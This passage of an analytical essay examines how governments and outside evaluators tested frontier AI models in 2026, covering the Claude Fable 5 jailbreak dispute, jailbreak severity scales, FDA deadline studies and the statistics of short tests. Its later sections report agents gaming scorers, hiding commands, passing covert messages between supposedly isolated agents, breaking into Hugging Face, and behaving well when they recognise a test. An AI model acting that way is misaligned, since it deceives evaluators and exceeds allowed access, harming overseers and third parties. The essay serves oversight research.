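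By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected partners. It responded by pausing some outside cyber tests and tightening its containment and monitoring. About a month later it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour, and the British findings may have contributed to that decision. But Anthropic already had similar evidence of its own, having reported on 30 July three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

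Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, although comparable American organisations had access, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The British testers who had seen the original behaviour could not check those figures before the launch.

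Private testers did examine Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests by three organisations of the model's safeguards against hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information on only two of 200 questions.

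These results look impressive because UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system in its Trends Report. Fable 5.1's safeguards may be much stronger than earlier ones, but the testers may also have been less skilled than UK AISI's or had less inside information than UK AISI usually gets. It is hard to tell without a UK AISI test of the same model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company says the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked real-looking software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings could both be true, because a model can reliably refuse to help criminals and still do harm while carrying out a legitimate task. Anyone who read only the jailbreak results would have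 missed this risk.

As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's blog had no evaluations of the latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Some may still appear, since the institutes took weeks to publish their results in 2024.

None of these cases is a clear example of a government tester publishing a risk estimate that contradicted the developer's, though the dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which the government imposed export controls, may come closest. One reason is that the institutes seldom publish overall risk estimates. They publish scores, times and descriptions of behaviour, which a developer can accept and still judge the model safe enough to release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

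### The results nobody has published

The cases above don't show how often government testing finds something. NIST had counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026, but only a few have been described publicly.

Suppose CAISI had done exactly 40. Four pieces of its work appear above from before that date: the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which led to no reported fix, and the work on ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters, which did. If each counts as one evaluation, the public success rate is two in four, or 50%. If none of the other 36 led to a fix, the true rate is two in 40, or 5%. If all of them did, it is 38 in 40, or 95%. The public record can't narrow the range any further. (CAISI may also count its evaluations differently, and some were of foreign models whose developers had not asked for help.)

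The British record has similar gaps. By the end of 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its blog named only five of them. The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

In medicine, the unpublished results are mostly negative ones, as in Erick Turner's study of antidepressants. The bias in AI testing is harder to predict. A test that finds nothing may never get a public report because it is dull, which would make government testing look more productive than it is. But officials have good reason to keep their most alarming findings secret, especially in biology and nuclear weapons, where a detailed report could help an attacker, and that secrecy would make the testing look less productive.

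The companies probably add to the first bias, because they decide what to put in their own posts. In September 2025, both governments relied on those posts to explain what their testers had achieved. Companies can post about a fixed flaw within weeks, but they usually have to keep an unfixed one secret, and a company that ignored a warning is unlikely to announce it.

Turner could measure the bias in medicine because the FDA had a list of the trials. The institutes could keep a similar list of AI tests without revealing any flaws. They could record each test when it begins, and later add whether it found anything new and whether the developer made a change.

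## What did testing catch and miss before the release of Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 is unusual because outsiders can compare what testers found before its release with what others found within days of it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. By the night of 12 June, nobody could use it because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls over a reported jailbreak. The controls lasted until 30 June.

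Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic added new filters so that it could sell Fable 5 to everyone. A small detector scans the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers blocked requests instead. When the filters work, a would-be hacker gets no more help from Fable 5 than from a model that was already on sale.

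### The tests before release

Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks, such as creating ransomware, and asked several groups to get the model to complete them. It chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to the model's lack of skill. The company expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable.

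The table gives the main results that Anthropic published in the system card on the day of release.

| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
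| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one method, about five more on another | Exploited a flaw in Firefox and did some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Similar filters | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
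| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final filters | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers to single requests, then some steps of longer tasks |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the bug bounty is weaker evidence than you might expect from its 1,000 hours. Most attempts were on Opus 4.8, whose filters were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Participants also could not heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters blocked them, both of which a real attacker might do.

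UK AISI made more progress in much less time. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. The unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on similar requests without success, so inventing a new method seems to have mattered more than trying many old ones. After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task.

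UK AISI was still changing its attack when Anthropic released the model. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. This was a useful warning, but nobody could tell from it whether another week would have produced a universal jailbreak. UK AISI called the results interim and said the time it had taken did not measure how strong the filters were.

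Anthropic argued for going ahead on the grounds that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in use. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. This plan could work even if UK AISI eventually found a universal jailbreak, but the safety of the release then depended on monitoring that the testers had not tried to evade.

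Much less is public about the American tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among those who had tested the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the system card's section on the hacking safeguards names no American agency. American testers may have missed the jailbreak that later caused trouble, seen it and thought it harmless, or never tested for anything like it.

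### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the filters. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. At 1 pm on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not give details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 pm. It barred all foreign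 nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The earlier testers had apparently not reported Amazon's exact jailbreak method. But ALICE had found that the filters treated borderline requests inconsistently, and the bug bounty had produced two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. Anthropic knew that Fable 5 had narrow weaknesses and had decided it could release the model with them.

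To steal a company's data, a hacker may have to find a flaw, exploit it, move from one computer to another and copy the data out. A universal jailbreak could let the hacker use the model for every step, while a narrow one helps with a single step and leaves the hacker to find another jailbreak or do the rest unaided. Testers therefore have good reason to look hardest for universal jailbreaks. But a model in which they find none can still have dozens of narrow ones, and a narrow jailbreak is serious if it unlocks the step that the hacker could not do alone.

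Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the "minor" jailbreak. The company had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A minor jailbreak gets only requests within that margin past the filters, and Anthropic classified Amazon's jailbreak as minor.

### The dispute over how serious it was

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks considered the model a cyberweapon and thought any way around its safeguards had to be serious.

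Administration officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic tried the same work on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If Anthropic is right, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new.

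*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed outside account. Moussouris runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She was not a neutral reviewer, since she read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, but she had at least seen the evidence. She thought the report showed the everyday work of people who defend software, and that Anthropic could not block this work without making the model worse for them.

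Dozens of other experts signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence of what other models could do, since they used those models at work, but it provides little evidence about what Amazon had found.

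The comparison with weaker models also does not show how Fable 5 would do on flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Moussouris reports that Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Weaker models could find these too. A tester could settle the question by trying Amazon's method on the harder flaws. Anthropic said the method exposed no special abilities and officials said it exposed all of them, but neither side described such a test.

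The government's concern had some basis. Anthropic pointed out in July that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published description of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it. In the same post, it listed exploit development among the uses Fable 5's filters were supposed to block. The one piece of demonstration code therefore looks like a failure of the filters, though perhaps a harmless one.

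The claim about full hacking abilities, however, has little public support. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age that in his early tests Fable 5 handed every turn of real, multi-step hacking work to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had promised. He was not using Amazon's method, though. The White House may have had another motive. Tom's Hardware cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said the officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If they acted partly on that suspicion, the strength of their response is a poor guide to how dangerous they thought the jailbreak was.

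### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and that the few answers that get through lack the detail to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this as one of the drawbacks, and complained after the relaunch of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

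CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that included the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with another part of the same department forcing the model off the market. Both judgements could be reasonable, because strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. Outsiders can't check this, because the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, without the methods or the number of attempts.

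The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about the lack of an agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Software companies already have a common scale for ordinary security flaws. The problem also affects testers outside government. Adam Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to his nonprofit, FAR.AI, when it reports a jailbreak, but then dispute how severe it is.

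In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with partners, who include Amazon. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed its own criteria a few days earlier in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The two proposals overlap a good deal:

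| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work on long tasks or only single questions? | No separate score | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate score |
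| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, the scores on the four criteria add up to a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

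Under this rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, but near the top if officials were right about the full hacking abilities. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which test to run, though that would not have ended the dispute in June. The rule about capability gain is sensible, but it is also the rule that best suits Anthropic's case, and the company published it after the dispute.

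CNAS would have the government do more of the work. CAISI and the NSA would collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and then judge their severity. That would address the main weakness of the evidence about Fable 5, which is that Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself.

Like the best-known drug reviews, this case can't show how much government testing is usually worth, because testing that succeeds without incident gets less attention. There is also no measured harm to compare with the losses from the shutdown. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no reports of a worrying jailbreak leading to a harmful result, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

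## How much do short deadlines and restricted access reduce what a reviewer finds?

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, UK AISI attacked the model's final filters for a few hours and then for about two more days. Nobody knows what the institute would have found with another two weeks. To measure how much reviewers miss because of a deadline, researchers need records of many reviews, some rushed and some not, and of what went wrong afterwards. They have such records for drugs but not yet for AI models.

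### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA had no deadlines for its reviews in the two decades before 1992. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then set limits of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard applications, later cut to ten.

The deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) followed applications month by month. Among priority drugs still under review, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen about twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

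In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied with Zucker and Avorn whether rushing to meet FDA deadlines let dangerous drugs through. They reported that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many.

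In his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. All were approved between 1993 and 2005. Based on these rounded percentages, the odds of a severe problem were about 3.4 times as high near a deadline, down from 5.3 times in the original version. If severe problems had been as common among the 88 drugs as among the others, about four would have had one instead of 13.

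The 2012 study looked for later safety problems in 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very uncertain. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

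Drugs approved close to a deadline may have more safety problems because riskier drugs take longer to review. If a drug's trials include worrying liver results, for example, FDA staff may ask the company more questions and the review may run up to the deadline. The drug may then get a boxed warning later because it was more dangerous from the start. Carpenter and colleagues tried to control for this using the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the study still left out obvious explanations and contained data errors. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken a position on the question.

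A third study looked at deadlines unrelated to the review clock. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. About 20% of approvals come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This pattern is harder to explain by some drugs being more difficult to review, because a drug's risks do not depend on the time of year. But regulators choose which applications to finish before a holiday, and their choice may not be random.

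CTV News reported that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, responded to the 2008 study by saying that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse approval. The same article lists rofecoxib (Vioxx) among the drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline and that later caused trouble. But a later placebo-controlled trial settled the question of rofecoxib's heart risk, so another month reviewing the application would hardly have helped.

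A more likely effect of rushing is a poor label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and had to hurry the wording of labels at the end of a review. A boxed warning that arrives two years late may therefore concern a risk that reviewers noticed but didn't have time to argue about. Deadlines probably do some harm, since Downing's later study also found more safety events among drugs approved near them. However, FDA economists think the true effect behind the threefold figure may be zero.

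A government AI tester is in a worse position than a rushed FDA reviewer. The FDA has the application for months before the last-minute rush begins, and it promises to meet its deadline for only 90% of applications, so it can run late on the hardest ones. A tester who gets 30 days or less with an AI model can't postpone the model's release.

### Study 329: a third of the patients' files

A reviewer with plenty of time can lose much of it to poor access. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had paid for the trial, known as Study 329. For eight weeks, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 took paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*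 and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective.

The reviewers had the protocol, GSK's full trial report and the patient-level data. After negotiation, GSK also let them see about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which the trial's doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. They could read the forms only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that in practice one person had to do nearly all of the work. They therefore checked the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients (34%). They chose the 85 who had dropped out according to the trial report and eight more who had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these patients' forms.

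In those forms, the researchers found 50 adverse events (side effects and other health problems) that the company had not copied into its patient listings, about a tenth of all the events in the forms. Of the 50, 23 were in patients on paroxetine, and about half of those were psychiatric. Nobody knows how many uncopied events are in the other 182 files. At the same rate per patient there would be about 98, but this is probably too high because the researchers had picked the patients most likely to have had problems.

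The researchers did not need the forms for their most important findings. Their calculations of the drug's effectiveness matched the company's trial report. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 2001 article had emphasised four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company said it had added them to an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, but the researchers never got that plan, despite asking repeatedly.

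The count of suicidal and self-injurious behaviour also rose mainly because the researchers read the trial report closely. The company had filed most of these events under "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings.

| Account of Study 329 | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article by Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's trial report, treatment phase | 7 | 3 | 1 |
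| Reanalysis, 2015, including the weeks when patients came off the drug | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Some of the increase comes from counting a longer period. The researchers also acknowledged that others might classify a few of the cases differently. Some of the researchers had come together because they doubted the 2001 article, so the team coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

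The remote desktop kept Le Noury and colleagues from reviewing two-thirds of the files, but they still reached their main conclusion. This suggests that an AI tester should first ask for the developer's test plan and a complete list of its results, which take little time to read and can show that a headline finding is misleading. The tester needs the transcripts to check whether the developer has given an alarming event a harmless-sounding label.

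### What a limited number of attempts can show

AI testers usually have to create their own evidence, and a short test limits how many attempts they can make. If a model fails each attempt independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 26% with 300 attempts and 95% with 3,000.

A tester who sees no failures can use the formula to work out how high the true failure rate could be. The usual upper bound is the rate at which seeing no failures would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 1% after 300 attempts without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

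For long hacking tasks, testers may make only ten attempts. If a model fails a simulated attack all ten times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so it might still succeed about one time in four.

These bounds are correct only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests and tries each one 100 times. If the model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the 3,000 attempts provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones would. If there are m attempts per request and results for the same request have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

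Deliberate attackers cause a bigger problem because they learn from each refusal and change the next request, so their attempts aren't a random sample. In the private bug bounty for Fable 5, participants made 2,000 submissions without a jailbreak, which would imply a failure rate below 0.15% if the submissions were random. Yet UK AISI got harmful answers to single questions within hours. The bounty participants may have been aiming at something harder, but their 2,000 failures are still weak evidence of what a more skilled team would achieve.

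It makes more sense to measure this kind of search in time than in attempts. Suppose a team needs m working days on average to find a certain attack, and its chance of finding it is the same each day until it succeeds. The chance that it succeeds within t working days is then 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Average time needed to find the attack | One week of testing | Two weeks | Four weeks | Twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
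| 5 working days | 63% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 20 working days | 22% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 100 working days | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |

If a developer gives the government all 30 days in the executive order, reviewers have about 21 working days, which is close to the table's four-week column. Extending a test from four weeks to twelve adds almost nothing for the easiest attack, but about 30 percentage points for the other two. Cutting it from four weeks to one lowers the figure in every row by a lot.

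Assuming a constant chance of discovery overstates what short tests find. Testers spend their first days learning how a system works and fixing their own software, so they usually find less in the first week than in the second. A bigger team can make up for some lost time, but ten people can't do ten weeks' work in one week if each step depends on the results of the last.

### How much computing the test allows

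Extra attempts help less if each one ends too early. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an AI agent may use on a task, to keep the test affordable and make models easier to compare. These limits used to matter little because older models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving. That has changed in hacking tests since November 2025. UK AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

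In a July 2026 briefing on the problem, the institute compared the time human experts need for a task with the tokens an agent needs, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks, and reviewers can't tell from the score whether a model lacks the skill or ran out of tokens.

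No model has completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measured hacking ability doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under that limit, every model would have failed the network attack. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to the institute's summary of the test, so even a limit 40 times as high did not reveal the most it could do.

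A tester may not always need to know the most a model can do. A small-time criminal may not be able to afford a billion tokens, and a test with a modest budget could describe quite well what that person gets from the model. A government that worries about foreign intelligence services needs the expensive test. The sensible course is to report scores at several budgets, and the institute wants anyone reading a cyber risk estimate to consider the budget behind it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that the "most informative evaluations may be expensive".

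A short deadline makes this worse, because developers also limit how fast a tester can use a model. Suppose a tester wants to make 100 attempts at tasks, using a billion tokens per attempt. With a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, the attempts take at least 42 hours, even if they all run at the same time. With a limit of 400 million, they could take just over four hours. By raising the limit, a developer can make a two-week test much more informative without extending it.

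Testers can also use their computing budget more efficiently. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test until the estimate is precise enough. This should save computing power on tasks where a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and leave more for other tasks.

### What each kind of access reveals

Black-box tests of a model's public version show whether its safeguards hold, while tests with the safeguards off show what the model can do. UK AISI therefore disables some safety filters for its hacking tests, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains.

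Three further kinds of access let testers examine more than the model's answers. Reasoning traces are the text a model generates before it answers or acts. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and a tester who has them can train the model further or examine its internal activity. Internal logs record the developer's tests, incidents and use of the model.

| Access | What a tester can find | What the tester may still miss |
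|---|---|---|
| Public version, black-box | Jailbreaks that an ordinary user could find | Abilities hidden by refusals |
| Safeguards reduced or off | What the model can do | How hard it is for a criminal to get that help |
| Reasoning traces | Why the model acted, and whether it took the task for a test | Motives that it did not write down |
| Weights | Abilities that appear after a little more training, and warning signs in the model's internal activity | What happened in the developer's own tests |
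| Internal logs and staff | Unreported tests and incidents | Events that nobody logged, or records that someone changed |

Deeper access doesn't replace the kinds of access listed above it in the table. A tester who has the weights but not the filters can't tell how well the finished product resists jailbreaks. A developer can give a tester some of the benefit of the weights without handing them over, for example by doing the extra training itself and letting the tester try the result.

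Logs are most useful when a test has side effects that nobody thought to score. During UK AISI's own hacking tests, agents carried out unauthorised attacks that their scores would not have revealed. UK AISI discovered the attacks because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July.

METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside tester. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved. In exchange for this access, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the report, so readers did not see everything METR had seen.

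### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, extra attempts help little. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. The expected failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, so a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

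Little public evidence supports any precise figure for how often models do this, but agents do pay attention to how a test might be scored. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of hacking tests called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". Agents read the published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. They then researched ways to make a forbidden method look legitimate.

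A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A tester who sees only the outcome can't tell whether a model made this mistake or knowingly attacked real people, and the two problems need different fixes.

Reasoning traces help here, because a model that notices it is being tested may say so in them. But testers can't rely on them completely. In about 7% of the transcripts from the ExploitGym runs, agents disguised one command as another. The disguises investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a really successful one might have left no trace. As with the altered mouse records at AveXis, the best protection is a second record that the person or agent under suspicion can't reach.

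### Six days with OpenAI's records

The details about ExploitGym come from an investigation that required inside access. During the tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what happened.

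METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days at OpenAI over three visits. It reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents could all install software from the same internal store, and they had discovered that they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

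Reading the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A company that thinks its agents wanted the answers might secure only the answers. If the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, the company also has to protect the scorer and the logs, and stop giving agents impossible tasks.

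The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which records they had. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample would make it hard to tell what the other agents on the message board were doing. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which were also in the first set. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding, so a report after the planned two days would have been considerably weaker.

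Six days was still very little time for this much material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Those agents made mistakes, in one case overlooking a large amount of data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

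They also could not run new experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They could ask the company for more data but could not search its systems themselves. The seven questions they had agreed to were about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

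OpenAI's staff had access to all these records and still did not prevent the attack. On 4 July, agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were sending messages again. An outside inspector with the same logs might have seen the danger, but only by reading the right ones during those few days, and it is much harder to know which ones to read before an attack than after it.

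### Evaluators who stay

A reviewer who stays for months doesn't have to wait for an incident or relearn the developer's systems for each model. Two developers began to offer such long stays in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, an arrangement it compared to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

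In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Long access should help most with the problems in the harder rows of the table on search times, and with problems that develop slowly. In the ExploitGym case, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Someone inside OpenAI that spring with permission to read training logs could have come across the boards. The terms of the August investigation did not allow a visitor to include that period in the inquiry.

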